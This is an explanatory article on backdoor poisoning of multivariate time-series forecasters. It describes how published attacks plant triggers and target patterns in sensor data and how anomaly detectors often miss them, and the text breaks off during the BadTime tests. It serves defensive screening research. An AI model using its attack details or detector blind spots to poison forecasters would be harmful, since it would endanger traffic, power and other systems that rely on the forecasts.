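# Detecting Poisoned Samples in Time-Series Training Data: Anomaly Screening, Frequency Filters and Their Limits

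## Time-series training data, backdoors and the measures of detection

A time series is a record of measurements at regular intervals, such as the number of vehicles that pass a road sensor every five minutes. Forecasting models learn from long records to predict the next values, and people rely on the predictions to time traffic lights, schedule power plants or prepare for epidemics. The records often come from public datasets or from sensors that the model's developers do not own. Anyone who can alter part of a record can influence the models that train on it without changing the models directly.

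A backdoor is a form of data poisoning that teaches a model a hidden response. The model forecasts normally until a short pattern, the trigger, appears in its input, and then it forecasts what the attacker chose. Researchers have planted backdoors in image classifiers since 2017. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended the attack to forecasts of many variables at once in *BACKTIME*, and Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran the first systematic trial of defences in *TIMEGUARD*. A defender tries to find the poisoned stretches of a series before or during training, or at least to keep the model from learning them.

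### From one series to thousands of samples

A multivariate series is a table with a row for each time step and a column, or channel, for each variable, such as the readings from one traffic sensor or weather instrument. To train a forecaster, software makes samples by sliding a window along the table one row at a time. In each window, the first L rows are the history, which the model receives as input, and the next H rows are the target, which it has to predict. A table of N rows yields N − L − H + 1 windows, so 10,000 rows with L = H = 12 make 9,977 training samples.

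With L = 3 and H = 2, the readings 5, 6, 8, 9, 7, 6 give two windows. The first has the history 5, 6, 8 and the target 9, 7. The second has the history 6, 8, 9 and the target 7, 6. The reading 9 is in the target of the first window and in the history of the second.

In forecasting, the time steps that follow the history serve as the labels, as Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) put it in *BadTime*. Unlike an image dataset, the training data therefore has no separate labels for a defender to audit. Correcting a suspicious value in the table is also awkward, because it changes the target of some windows and the history of others. A defender can avoid this by relabelling, which replaces suspect targets with estimates and leaves the histories as received.

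### Backdoors and the attacks that resemble them

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on predictive models by the attacker's goal and what the attacker must control. Availability poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and operators usually notice it because the model's ordinary performance figures drop. Targeted poisoning changes the predictions for a few chosen inputs and needs no trigger. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data, because the attacker must also insert the trigger into the live input.

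In return, the attacker gets a model that seems to work normally. On PEMS03, a dataset of 358 traffic sensors, Lin and colleagues found that their attack, BackTime, raised the average error of three forecasting models on ordinary inputs from 17.27 to 18.23, or about 6%. *The Target Betrays the Trigger* (Obioma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger increase on a set of 321 electricity load records, with a mean error of 369 for models trained on the clean series and 611 for poisoned models. But a defender who has only the poisoned series can't make this comparison, and may well conclude that electricity load is hard to forecast.

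Screening training data cannot detect evasion, NIST's term for altering inputs at test time, because evasion leaves the training data unchanged. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) describes an attacker who changes some of the external inputs to a load forecaster, so that grid operators draw up plans for restoring power that fail under the actual load. The attack in *INTARG* (2026) changes only the few time steps of a live power series where a change does the most damage.

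Screening also fails against an attacker who runs the training. Xiang and colleagues consider a victim who uploads a time series to an outside training platform that the attacker controls. The attacker poisons the data after the upload, so the owner never sees the poisoned samples.

Most backdoor research concerns classification, where the attacker adds a trigger to some training examples and flips their labels. For example, the attacker might add a small patch to one corner of some pictures and label them all "cat", so that the model learns to classify pictures with the patch as cats. Forecasting has no labels to flip, so the attacker inserts a trigger into the series and follows it with a target pattern, the future values that the attacker wants the model to forecast whenever the trigger appears. With enough such pairs in the training data, the model learns that the target pattern follows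 the trigger.

A target pattern is harder to recognise as false than the label "cat" on a picture of a dog, because it is a short run of numbers that might have occurred. Defences that compare a model's behaviour across output classes also cannot be used, because there are no classes to compare. However, the target pattern has to be in the training series itself, where the defender can look for it, so Lin and colleagues limit the size of both the target pattern and the trigger.

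### What each side knows and controls

In the standard setting, the attacker has access to the whole training series and overwrites the data in some channels, at some times, with a trigger and a target pattern. Each such insertion is a poisoning event. Lin and colleagues use a 4-step trigger and a 7-step target pattern, with events at 3% of time steps (the temporal poisoning rate) in 30% of channels (the spatial rate), and later papers have mostly kept these values. The attacker does not control the training. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Immediate Activation*, assume that the attacker does not even know the design of the victim model, which is later trained on the poisoned data, and must prepare the attack on a substitute model.

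At deployment, the attacker needs access again to insert the trigger into the live readings. They could tamper with the data feed. Liu and colleagues also suggest physical means, such as holding back traffic at a junction so that the sensors accurately record a traffic pattern that contains the trigger. Either way, the attacker must work in real time with only the readings up to that moment, a constraint that does not apply to altering a photograph.

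The defender has one series and no reason to trust any part of it. In Obioma and colleagues' version, the defender knows only L, H, the sampling interval and the number of steps in a day, and does not know the trigger, the target pattern, the poisoned channels and times, or the poisoning rate. Some defences ask for a small verified clean sample. Nguyen and colleagues object that such samples are costly to obtain for time series, which seems right. Verifying sensor data requires a second source for the same readings, and a defender who had a trustworthy one could train on it instead. Inspecting the data by eye is not much of a substitute either. Lin and colleagues note that people read plots of raw series far less well than pictures or text, so they use anomaly detectors to judge how well their poison is hidden.

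It is unclear how much of this happens outside the laboratory. The real poisoning cases that NIST lists involve a chatbot, an email spam filter and a malware-scanning service, but no forecaster. In all three, attackers fed bad samples to a system that kept learning after its release. A forecaster that retrains on incoming sensor data is vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

### How far one poisoning event spreads

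A temporal rate of 3% means that 3% of the time steps are altered. The share of windows that contain altered data is much larger, because each time step belongs to many windows.

Suppose the attacker alters a stretch of k consecutive steps. The first window to touch it is the one whose last target step falls on the start of the stretch. The last is the one whose oldest history step falls on its end. Between the two lie L + H + k − 1 positions, the formula that Obioma and colleagues give. With L = H = 12, a 4-step trigger and a 7-step target pattern directly after it, k is 11 and a single event touches 12 + 12 + 11 − 1 = 34 windows. They are not all alike:

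| Windows | Altered data in the history | Altered data in the target |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | none | part or all of the event |
| 3 | part of the trigger | rest of the trigger, whole target pattern |
| 1 | whole trigger | whole target pattern |
| 6 | whole trigger, start of the target pattern | rest of the target pattern |
| 12 | part or all of the event | none |

Of the 34 windows that contain altered values, only one contains the complete trigger followed by the complete target pattern. Lin and colleagues assume that the backdoor responds only to a complete trigger, and they weight each window by how much of the target pattern is still ahead of it. By that rule, 7 of the 34 windows help train the backdoor to some degree. The other 27 train the model to do something else; the first 12, for instance, train it to expect an event that nothing in the history predicts. Anyone who reports how many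 "poisoned windows" a detector caught has to decide which of these to count, and the choice can change the result considerably.

If events start at a random 3% of time steps, a window stays clean only when no event starts at any of the 34 steps from which it would reach the window. The chance of that is 0.97 to the power 34, or about 0.36, so about 64% of windows contain at least one altered value. A defender who discarded all of these windows would lose most of the training set. Most of the discarded values would be unaltered, because a whole event fills 11 of the 24 steps in 30% of the channels, which is about 14% of the values in the window.

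Events in real attacks are less scattered than the 64% estimate assumes. BackTime poisons the time steps where a clean model forecasts worst, and those tend to be close together. When Obioma and colleagues ran it on the electricity data against iTransformer, one of their six forecasting models, 85% of the events fell within the same sixth of the day. Events that are close together share windows, so fewer windows are affected. If events never overlap, the altered steps make up 3% × 11 = 33% of the series. Packing them into one block would affect only about a third of the windows, while spacing the events evenly, about one every 33 steps, would affect every window. The 64% figure indicates the scale of the problem, but the true share depends on the attack.

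### Scoring a detector

A detector scores each item, which can be a window, a time step or a channel, and the defender flags the items that score above a threshold. Detection figures for one type of item do not apply to another.

Suppose a detector screens 1,000 windows, 100 of them poisoned, and flags 80 of the poisoned windows and 45 of the 900 clean ones. Its true positive rate, which many papers call recall, is 80/100 = 0.80. Its false positive rate is the share of clean windows that it flags, 45/900 = 0.05. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 80/125 = 0.64. Some papers combine precision and recall into the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.71 here. Precision drops as poisoned windows get rarer, even if the true and false positive rates stay the same, so a precision figure means little unless the share of poisoned windows is also known.

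All of these depend on the threshold, but the area under the curve (AUC) does not. The AUC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned item above a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two poisoned windows score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean windows score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The poisoned window scores higher in five of the six poisoned-clean pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

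A detector can have a decent AUC and still be useless. Of two detectors with an AUC of 0.8, one might rank half of the poisoned samples as more suspicious than every clean one, while the other might find none until it has flagged a fifth of the clean data. Defenders can tolerate few false alarms, so they need to know the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, and a paper that reports only the AUC omits it.

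### Scoring the attack

A defender also needs to know whether the trained model still obeys the trigger, and what the defence did to its ordinary forecasts.

Clean error is the model's error on inputs without a trigger, usually measured as the mean absolute error. If the true values are 100, 110 and 120 and the forecasts are 104, 108 and 123, the absolute errors are 4, 2 and 3, and their mean is 3.

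Suppose the attacker now inserts a trigger and wants the forecast 100, 130, 160, and the model returns 100, 125, 150. This forecast is on average 5 away from the attacker's target and 15 away from the truth, so Obioma and colleagues would count it as a success. The attack success rate is the share of triggered forecasts that are closer to the target than to the true values, with each attacked channel in each window counted separately. If 150 of 200 are closer to the target, the rate is 0.75. This measure is coarse because a forecast that is barely closer to the target counts as much as one that matches it exactly. Many papers therefore also report the attack error, which is the distance between the triggered forecast and the target, or 5 in this example. Defenders want this error to be high, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that it also rises when a defence has simply ruined the model, so it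 should be read alongside the clean error.

Some forecasts are close to the attacker's target by chance, even without the trigger. To correct for this, the implanted effect is the success rate with the trigger minus the same model's success rate on the same windows without it. If 30 of the 200 forecasts are closer to the target without the trigger, that rate is 0.15 and the implanted effect is 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60. Obioma and colleagues report that BackTime's success rate, averaged over five datasets and six model designs, is 0.795 with the trigger and 0.151 without it, an implanted effect of 0.644.

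The name is a little misleading, though, because a trigger is a change in recent history, and a forecaster is supposed to react to recent history. A model that never saw poison may therefore respond as well. Obioma and colleagues found that models trained on clean data showed an effect of 0.115 for BackTime's trigger. For TDBA, the attack of Liu and colleagues, the clean models showed 0.207 and the poisoned ones 0.185. From those averages, it is hard to say that TDBA's poisoning implanted anything beyond what its trigger does by itself. An effect of 0.1 or 0.2 after a defence may likewise be unrelated to leftover poison, and only a comparison with a clean-trained model can settle it.

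### Signals as sums of cycles

Some screening methods examine how fast a series changes, and for this they use the discrete Fourier transform. Any run of N evenly spaced samples is the sum of a constant and a set of regular cycles that fit into the run once, twice, three times and so on. The transform works out how strong each cycle is and where in its swing it starts. Nothing gets lost on the way, and the inverse transform returns the original samples. For samples x₀ to x_{N−1}, the value for the cycle that repeats m times is

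X_m = Σ x_n · e^(−2πi·mn/N), with the sum running from n = 0 to N − 1.

The exponential is shorthand for a cosine wave and a sine wave, and the sum measures how closely the samples follow each of them.

The series 10, 12, 10, 12 is a constant 11 plus a cycle of −1, +1, −1, +1. That cycle lasts two samples, and no faster one can appear in the data, because a cycle needs at least one high sample and one low one. For a sensor that reports every five minutes, the shortest cycle that can appear is ten minutes. Anything faster is recorded as a slower cycle that did not occur, which engineers call aliasing.

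High-frequency content is the part of a signal that changes from one sample to the next, near the limit of one cycle every two samples. Trends and daily cycles are low-frequency. In five-minute data, a daily cycle lasts 288 samples. A transform of a 12-sample window can only represent cycles of 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and 2 samples, so it cannot isolate the daily cycle as a transform of the whole series can. The frequencies an alteration affects also depend on its shape. A single stray reading contributes equally to every frequency, while a smooth hump many samples wide contributes almost entirely to the low frequencies, where the natural rhythms of the series already are.

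## What the published attacks write into the data

The first time-series backdoors targeted classifiers, which assign a whole recording to a class, such as a heartbeat to a diagnosis. Attacks on forecasters came later. The attacks vary a lot in how easily a defender can see the traces they leave.

### Triggers in classification data

TimeTrojan, from 2022, was one of the earliest attacks designed for time-series classifiers. As Xiang and colleagues describe it, the attacker finds which time steps most influence a model's decision, writes the trigger there, and tunes its values with an evolutionary search. The altered readings can therefore be anywhere in a recording, so a defender who checks only the start or the end may miss them.

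Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series*, compared crude and subtle triggers on 13 datasets, from heart recordings to network traffic. They poisoned 10% of the training samples each time. The crudest trigger was a block covering the first 5% of the sample, which alternated between the highest and lowest values of the series. It is easy to see and worked badly. Classifiers put between 42.5% and 62.4% of the triggered test samples in the attacker's class. Some of that was probably chance, since the BirdChicken dataset has only two classes and the success rates there were about 50%.

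Imitation power-line noise, the hum that electrical wiring leaves in heart recordings, did better. Adding it to the whole sample at 10% of the signal's range succeeded 64% to 81% of the time but left a visible sawtooth.

Jiang and colleagues' own attack uses a generator, a small neural network that receives a sample and returns a trigger made for it. The trigger is a smooth ripple that runs the full length of the recording and is hard to see even next to the original. The attacker caps it at 10% of the sample's range, and in practice it averaged 2.1%. Classifiers that the victim trained on this data gave triggered samples the attacker's chosen label 81.6% of the time on average, and lost about five percentage points of accuracy on clean samples. When the attacker also ran the training, the success rate was 100% in 19 of 39 experiments and averaged 98.2% in the rest. Because every sample has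 its own trigger, a defender who finds one cannot find the others by searching for copies of it. The defender can still look for the false labels, which is not possible with forecasting data.

### BackTime

In BackTime, the attack by Lin and colleagues, the attacker overwrites readings in 30% of the channels simultaneously with a 4-step trigger and a 7-step target pattern. The four trigger readings are slightly above or below the last reading before the trigger, and the target pattern likewise starts from the level just before it. A limit proportional to each channel's standard deviation keeps the changes small, so a sensor on a quiet road gets a smaller trigger than one on a motorway.

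Altered readings are therefore close to their neighbours, and a check for impossible values will not find them. But the event also replaces the real readings for those 11 steps. Suppose a road sensor counts 100 vehicles just before the morning rush, and traffic then rises to 160 over the next 55 minutes. The poisoned record wavers around 100, follows the target pattern up to 120 and back, and then jumps to 160 when the genuine readings resume. The attacker matches only the start of the event to the genuine readings, so a jump at the end is worth looking for. The jump will be largest when traffic is changing quickly. Many events probably fall at such times, because Lin and colleagues place them where a clean model forecasts worst.

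A graph neural network generates the triggers. It treats channels as points in a graph, links those that behave alike, and calculates each trigger from the readings just before it, so that related channels get related triggers. Lin and colleagues also train it with a penalty that makes the trigger fluctuate like natural noise. Because the trigger is only four readings long, these fluctuations are changes from one reading to the next, which are high-frequency content. The target pattern is longer and can be much smoother.

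Obioma and colleagues measured BackTime's success rate on five datasets. Averaged over six model designs, it ranged from 0.707 on the traffic dataset PEMS04 to 0.880 on weather data. On PEMS03, the triggered forecasts missed the attacker's target by 17.5 vehicles on average, compared with 39.1 after the researchers repaired the training targets. The poisoned models' ordinary forecasts were off by 19.1, so the attacker steers the forecast about as accurately as the model predicts real traffic. One of the six designs, Informer, barely responded to the trigger even after poisoning.

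Obioma and colleagues also tested which parts of the PEMS03 poison are needed. The complete poison had an implanted effect of 0.806. With the triggers alone, the effect fell to 0.023, as expected, since there was nothing for the model to learn. With the target patterns alone, it was still 0.745, so a model trained without the trigger moved its forecasts towards the attacker's target when the trigger appeared.

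Overlapping windows may explain this odd result. Some windows have the start of the target pattern in the history and the rest in the target, so the model can learn that a small simultaneous disturbance in a hundred channels comes before the rest of the pattern. The trigger is also a small simultaneous disturbance in those channels. The same experiments give this explanation some support, because the effect of the full poison fell to 0.083 when the researchers moved the events to different times in different channels. The trigger may be the least important thing for a defender to find, since most of the damage comes from a target pattern that appears in many channels at once.

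### Delays, fixed triggers and borrowed data

TDBA, published in March 2026, removes BackTime's rigid timing. Liu and colleagues let the target pattern start some steps after the trigger, with a different delay in each channel, and shape the trigger to encode the delay. They also change the function that limits the trigger's size to get smoother values. In their experiments the forecast has 12 steps and the target pattern 7, so the delay can be at most 5 steps, or 25 minutes in traffic data sampled every five minutes. Their motivating example involves a much longer delay, with an attacker delaying false congestion by up to two and a half hours.

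TDBA worked well on weather data. Its two versions brought triggered forecasts to an average distance of 3.48 and 3.68 from the target, compared with 23.22 for BackTime, which was not designed for varying delays. On PEMS03 the distances were 19.72 and 17.21, compared with 22.04 for BackTime, and the models' ordinary errors were about as large. This fits the small implanted effect that Obioma and colleagues found for TDBA. BackTime depends on synchronised events, so TDBA's effect may be small because the delays that make it flexible also break up the simultaneous movement.

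Whether TDBA stays in the same channels matters for screening. Liu and colleagues write that they selected the attacked channels at random for each injection. If that means a new draw of 30% for every event, a channel has about a 3% chance (0.7^10) of escaping ten events, and a realistic number of events would leave practically no channel clean. Obioma and colleagues treat the attacked channels as one fixed set. A defence that looks for a poisoned minority of channels and repairs them from the others makes sense if the set is fixed, but could fail completely if the channels are redrawn for each event.

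DEBA-MTS, by Zhong and colleagues, and IFBA, by Li and colleagues, also appeared in 2026. Obioma and colleagues ran DEBA-MTS from its released code but rebuilt IFBA from its published algorithm, so their IFBA results depend on how faithful the rebuilt version is. In DEBA-MTS, the attacker trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct it, and uses the reconstruction error to choose which channels and segments to poison. The trigger is fixed, and the target pattern is the same as BackTime's. In IFBA, the attacker chooses channels and times based on how consistent their frequency content is, and a recurrent network, which reads a series step by step, generates a trigger to suit the context. Each attack altered about 30% of the channels in these tests.

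DEBA-MTS had implanted effects between 0.600 and 0.998 across the five datasets, and IFBA between 0.577 and 0.961. On PEMS03, with the same victim model, the figures were 0.795 for DEBA-MTS, 0.639 for IFBA and 0.806 for BackTime. So DEBA-MTS's fixed trigger did almost as well as BackTime's generated ones. In classification, by contrast, Jiang and colleagues found that fixed patterns were the weakest of all, although theirs were also much cruder. Poisoning a forecaster evidently doesn't require a clever trigger, so defenders can't assume they will find one.

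Researchers use several simple triggers as baselines, and these are worth screening for because they take little effort. Nguyen and colleagues include a random pattern that is the same at every event, and a single learned trigger adapted from the classification attack FreqBack. In another baseline, called Manhattan, the attacker searches the clean data for moments that already resemble the target pattern and copies the readings that came before them to use as the trigger. In Liu and colleagues' tests on PEMS03, this brought forecasts to within 18.61 of the target, a result between those of the two versions of TDBA. On PEMS04 and PEMS08, it did worse than random noise. When it works, it is a difficult case for a defender because the trigger consists entirely of real readings copied from elsewhere in the data.

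### How closely the planted patterns repeat

A model learns a backdoor from repeated examples, and the repetition is visible in the series. Obioma and colleagues measured this repetition with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two stretches of data have the same shape, whatever their level or scale, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. They compared the patterns that BackTime and TDBA had planted in the same channel at different events, using the true poisoning times, which a defender would not have.

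The target patterns had a median correlation of 1.000 on every dataset, because both attacks reuse one shape and only move it up or down to fit the local level. Clean stretches of traffic and weather data, taken from the same channels at the same times on other days, had median correlations of 0.004 or less. Targets planted at the same event also had a correlation of 1.000 across channels, compared with between −0.052 and 0.162 for clean traffic and weather data from the same channels.

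Poisoning is harder to detect in electricity load data because consumption follows much the same curve every day. A clean stretch correlates with the same stretch of the next day at 0.719 to 0.978, depending on which times the attacker picked, so repetition alone is no evidence of poisoning. A defender has to check whether a pattern repeats more than the time of day would explain.

Triggers vary more than targets, but they are often similar even though the attacks generate a new one for every event. On the traffic datasets, BackTime's triggers had median correlations of 0.955 to 0.993 with each other, and TDBA's had 0.994 to 1.000. They were less alike on electricity data, with medians of 0.780 for BackTime and 0.619 for TDBA, and TDBA's median on weather data was 0.811. These figures are averages of widely varying results. For one of the six models on PEMS08, the BackTime triggers correlated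 at only 0.526. The triggers are also only four readings long, and unrelated four-step stretches will often look alike by chance. The seven-step target is a better clue because it is longer and repeats exactly, in many channels at once.

However, researchers use perfect repetition partly out of habit. A model trained to minimise its average error learns whatever the targets have in common, so the attacker needs only a shared tendency, such as a rise of a certain size. Obioma and colleagues confirmed that attackers who vary the shape and keep the rise can still implant a strong backdoor.

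### BadTime

BackTime and TDBA steer forecasts of 12 steps. Xiang and colleagues designed BadTime, first published in 2025, to control forecasts of up to 720 steps. It differs from the other attacks in almost every trace it leaves in the data.

The attacker picks a target channel whose forecast they want to control and splits the trigger between the two channels that most influence it, one of which is usually the target itself. Each of the two gets 14 altered readings in a 96-step history. In the electricity data, the attack alters 2 of the 321 channels, while BackTime would alter 96 channels. The attacker places each piece of the trigger at the delay, up to 50 steps, at which its channel best predicts the target, so the pieces need not be at the end of the history or at the same time.

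To build the trigger, the attacker finds the moment when the target channel most resembled the target pattern, copies the readings that preceded it, and adjusts them during training. One penalty discourages large jumps between neighbouring readings, and another discourages values outside the channel's past range. The resulting trigger is smooth, plausible and made mostly of slow variation, and Xiang and colleagues found that two anomaly detectors performed close to chance at detecting it. However, every poisoned window contains the same trigger until the attacker next adjusts it. The target pattern also repeats, and at 52 steps it is far longer than BackTime's.

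Xiang and colleagues tested BadTime on seven datasets and six model designs, with 10% of the training windows poisoned and forecasts of 96 steps. Forecasts from models trained on clean data were on average 0.72 away from the attacker's target forecast, in units of the standardised data. BackTime reduced this distance only to 0.673, and BadTime reduced it to 0.288, while the error on ordinary inputs rose by 0.7%. At 720 steps, on one dataset and one model, the distances were 0.960 for a clean model, 0.857 for BackTime and 0.505 for BadTime. BadTime gets weaker as the forecast gets longer, but BackTime has little effect at either length.

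The comparison is not quite fair, because in BadTime the attacker controls the training. They can give the poisoned windows extra weight and adjust the trigger during training. They also don't need to alter the series. BadTime writes the trigger and the target pattern into individual windows as the model trains, so the same reading can be false in one window and genuine in the next. Someone with all the training windows could find the poison by checking whether overlapping windows agree, but the victim never sees them. So the traces of BadTime are useful mainly for checking live inputs, or for screening training data if an attacker who can only poison data borrows its trigger design.

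### Cases outside the laboratory

There seems to be no public record of a backdoor in a deployed forecasting or sensor system, and NIST's real poisoning cases do not include one. The papers on these attacks describe hypothetical scenarios instead. Liu and colleagues imagine an attacker who worsens rush-hour congestion, and Xiang and colleagues imagine one who causes blackouts with false load forecasts. The results in these papers all come from benchmark datasets.

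The lack of reported cases is only mildly reassuring, because a backdoored forecaster's failure looks like any other bad forecast, and few operators would respond by searching years of training data. Another possible reason for the lack of reports is that an attacker who can write a trigger into live sensor readings can often do harm by falsifying those readings directly, without poisoning training data months in advance.

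The known traces come from attacks that researchers designed, often with shared settings. A real attacker has no reason to use a 4-step trigger or 30% of the channels, so a screening method that depends on those numbers may work only on benchmarks.

### The traces side by side

For BackTime and TDBA, the correlations are the lowest and highest of Obioma and colleagues' medians for the five datasets.

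| Attack | Size of the trigger | Speed of change | Repetition of the trigger | Repetition of the target | Channels altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed block (classification) | highest and lowest values of the series | abrupt jumps | identical | same false label | — |
| Power-line noise (classification) | 10% of the signal's range | fast, sawtooth | identical | same false label | all |
| Generated trigger (classification) | at most 10% of the range, 2.1% on average | smooth | different in every sample | same false label | all |
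| BackTime | limited by the channel's standard deviation | fast, like noise | correlation 0.78–0.99 | correlation 1.00, at the same time in all attacked channels | 30% |
| TDBA | limited by the channel's standard deviation | designed to be smoother than BackTime | correlation 0.62–1.00 | correlation 1.00, with delays that differ by channel | 30%, possibly redrawn for each event |
| DEBA-MTS | — | — | identical | same shape as BackTime | about 30% |
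| IFBA | — | — | varies with context | same shape, moved to the local level | about 30% |
| BadTime | within the channel's past range | smooth | identical between adjustments | identical | 2 for the trigger, 1 for the target |

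## Screening the raw series with anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector scores each part of a dataset by how unusual it is. To screen a time series, a defender first removes the daily and weekly cycles, because the largest movements in raw data are usually ordinary ones, like the morning rise in traffic. The defender then scores each remaining step or short segment and flags those with the highest scores. The score can measure how far a reading is from the usual value at that time of day, how badly a neural network reconstructs it, or how far it is from a forecast based on related channels.

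### Distance from the usual value

The easiest way to remove the daily cycle is to compare each reading only with readings from the same time of day on other days. Comparing Mondays only with Mondays also removes the weekly cycle, but leaves fewer readings to compare. A three-month record has about 90 readings for each time of day and only 13 for each time of the week.

The ordinary z-score is a reading's distance from the mean, divided by the standard deviation. A large outlier distorts both and partly hides itself. The robust z-score replaces them with the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the distances from the median:

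z = (x − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. A common rule flags scores above 3 or below −3.

Suppose a road sensor recorded these counts at 8:15 on nine weekdays: 96, 104, 99, 160, 101, 93, 105, 98, 100. The median is 100. The sorted distances from it are 0, 1, 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 7 and 60, so the MAD is 4 and the denominator is 5.93. The reading of 160 scores 60/5.93 = 10.1, far above the threshold. Its ordinary z-score is only 2.6, because the spike raises the mean to 106.2 and the standard deviation to 20.5. No value among nine can have an ordinary z-score above 2.67, however large it is.

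Now replace the spike with a smooth bump that peaks at 112. The median and the MAD at 8:15 stay the same. If they are also 100 and 4 at the neighbouring times, the scores are:

| Time | Count with spike | Score | Count with bump | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 101 | 0.2 | 103 | 0.5 |
| 8:05 | 98 | −0.3 | 107 | 1.2 |
| 8:10 | 103 | 0.5 | 110 | 1.7 |
| 8:15 | 160 | 10.1 | 112 | 2.0 |
| 8:20 | 97 | −0.5 | 110 | 1.7 |
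| 8:25 | 102 | 0.3 | 107 | 1.2 |
| 8:30 | 99 | −0.2 | 103 | 0.5 |

The bump adds 52 vehicles in total, nearly as many as the spike, but no single reading scores close to 3. Scoring the whole segment may not catch it either, because the score depends on how correlated the deviations at neighbouring steps are. If they were independent, the typical deviation of a seven-step total would be 5.93 × √7 = 15.7, and the bump would score 3.3. If they were perfectly correlated, the typical deviation would be 5.93 × 7 = 41.5, and the bump would score 1.3. Real traffic is somewhere in between, since a road that is busy at 8:00 is usually still busy at 8:30.

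The Hampel filter applies the same formula to a short sliding window of the series instead of to other days, so it doesn't require knowing the daily cycle. For each reading, it computes the median and the MAD over a window, such as that reading and the three on either side, and replaces the reading with the median if it scores beyond 3. In the example, the seven readings centered on the spike have a median of 101 and a MAD of 2. The spike scores 19.9, so the filter replaces it with 101. The peak of the bump scores 1.1 and stays unchanged.

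A Hampel filter works only if most of the readings in its window are genuine. The BackTime attack overwrites 11 steps in a row, so a seven-step window in the middle of those steps contains only altered values. The window needs at least 23 readings, or nearly two hours of five-minute data, to keep 11 altered readings in the minority. Real traffic changes so much in two hours that the MAD becomes large and the scores become small.

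Both methods have two practical problems. At night, many sensors report the same count for hours, which makes the MAD zero and the score undefined, so the denominator needs a minimum value. Both methods also test so many readings that even a low error rate produces many false flags. If clean readings followed a normal distribution exactly, 0.27% of them would score beyond 3, or about 280 false flags a day across the 358 sensors in the PEMS03 traffic dataset.

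Comparing each moment with others at the same time of day is still worthwhile. Obioma and colleagues use robust scores to pick out suspicious moments, then check whether the readings at those moments repeat more than the time of day would explain. Their method wrongly flagged 124 clean channels in poisoned data when it scored each moment against the same time of day, and 394 when it scored each moment against the whole series.

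### Reconstruction error

USAD, short for unsupervised anomaly detection, is a neural network that learns to reproduce normal data and then scores new data by how badly it reproduces them. Audibert, Michiardi and colleagues (*USAD*, 2020) developed it for the telecoms company Orange, whose computer systems had too many sensors for experts to monitor by hand.

The network consists of two autoencoders with a shared encoder, which compresses a window of readings, and separate decoders, which reconstruct it. In the first phase of training, both autoencoders learn to reproduce their input. In the second phase, the first autoencoder learns to produce copies that the second cannot distinguish from real data, while the second learns to distinguish them.

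*Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) gives the score for a window y as

α·|y − AE₁(y)| + β·|y − AE₂(AE₁(y))|, with α + β = 1.

*Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* uses AE₁(y) for the first autoencoder's reconstruction of the window and AE₂(AE₁(y)) for the second autoencoder's reconstruction of that output. The second term makes the score more sensitive. *Distinguishing indistinguishable attractors* (2026) explains that this is because the adversarial part amplifies the error on inputs unlike the training data.

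Suppose α and β are both 0.5. For the spike of 160, the first copy might be 110 and the second 105, which gives a score of 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 55 = 52.5. For the bump's peak of 112, the copies might be 110 and 108, which gives 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. A network trained on many ordinary mornings can copy the bump closely because those mornings contain similar gentle rises.

### Departure from related channels

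GDN, the graph deviation network, checks whether each sensor behaves as related sensors suggest it should. Deng and Hooi (2021), in *Graph Neural Network-Based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, designed it to find faults and attacks in industrial plants and tested it on data from two water treatment plants. It works as follows:

1. Each sensor gets a list of numbers that describes its behaviour. The numbers start at random and change during training.
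2. The network links each sensor to the k sensors with the most similar lists.
3. It forecasts each sensor's next reading from the recent readings of that sensor and its linked neighbours, giving more weight to the more informative ones.
4. It takes the absolute forecast error, subtracts the sensor's median error and divides by the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the errors.
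5. The score of a time step is the highest value for any sensor, smoothed with a moving average.

Suppose the forecast for a busy road is off by 18 vehicles, and the road's errors have a median of 8 and an interquartile range of 5. The road's value is (18 − 8)/5 = 2. The forecast for a quiet road is off by 6 vehicles, but that road's errors have a median of 2 and an interquartile range of 1, so its value is (6 − 2)/1 = 4. The time step's score before smoothing is 4, the larger of the two values.

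Deng and Hooi take the maximum across sensors because a fault may affect only one. Against BackTime, this discards the best evidence, which is how many sensors deviate together. A step where 107 sensors deviate by 2 gets the same score as a step where only one does. GDN also forecasts only from past readings, so after the first step of an event its input includes altered values, and later forecasts start from the false level.

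### Tests on BackTime

Lin and colleagues trained GDN and USAD on the clean test portion of each dataset and ran them on the poisoned training portion. This favours the defender, who would not normally have clean data from the same sensors.

The detectors still did little better than chance. Across five datasets, GDN's AUC ranged from 0.527 to 0.645, and was highest on the weather data. USAD's ranged from 0.498 to 0.539.

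USAD had an F1 score of zero on four datasets, so at its threshold it found no altered steps. GDN scored between 0.497 and 0.501 on four datasets and 0.60 on weather data. It may have flagged nearly every step in the four datasets where it scored about 0.50, because a detector that flags every step would get that score if poisoning events never overlap. About a third of the time steps would then be altered, giving a precision of 0.33 and a recall of 1.

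The scoring may slightly understate the detectors' accuracy. An event often ends with a jump, which falls on the first genuine reading after it. A detector that flags this step has found a real trace of the attack, but the flag is a false alarm if only altered steps count as correct. Smoothing the scores, as GDN does, can also push a flag past the end of a short event. Someone screening data by hand would do better to accept flags within a few steps of an event.

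### Tests on BadTime

Xiang and colleagues ran the same two detectors on BadTime, whose triggers come from real stretches of the data. They trained the detectors on clean data and set the threshold to flag 5% of clean items, so guessing at the same rate would catch 5% of the poisoned ones. As a control, they shifted the readings at the trigger's positions by three standard deviations.

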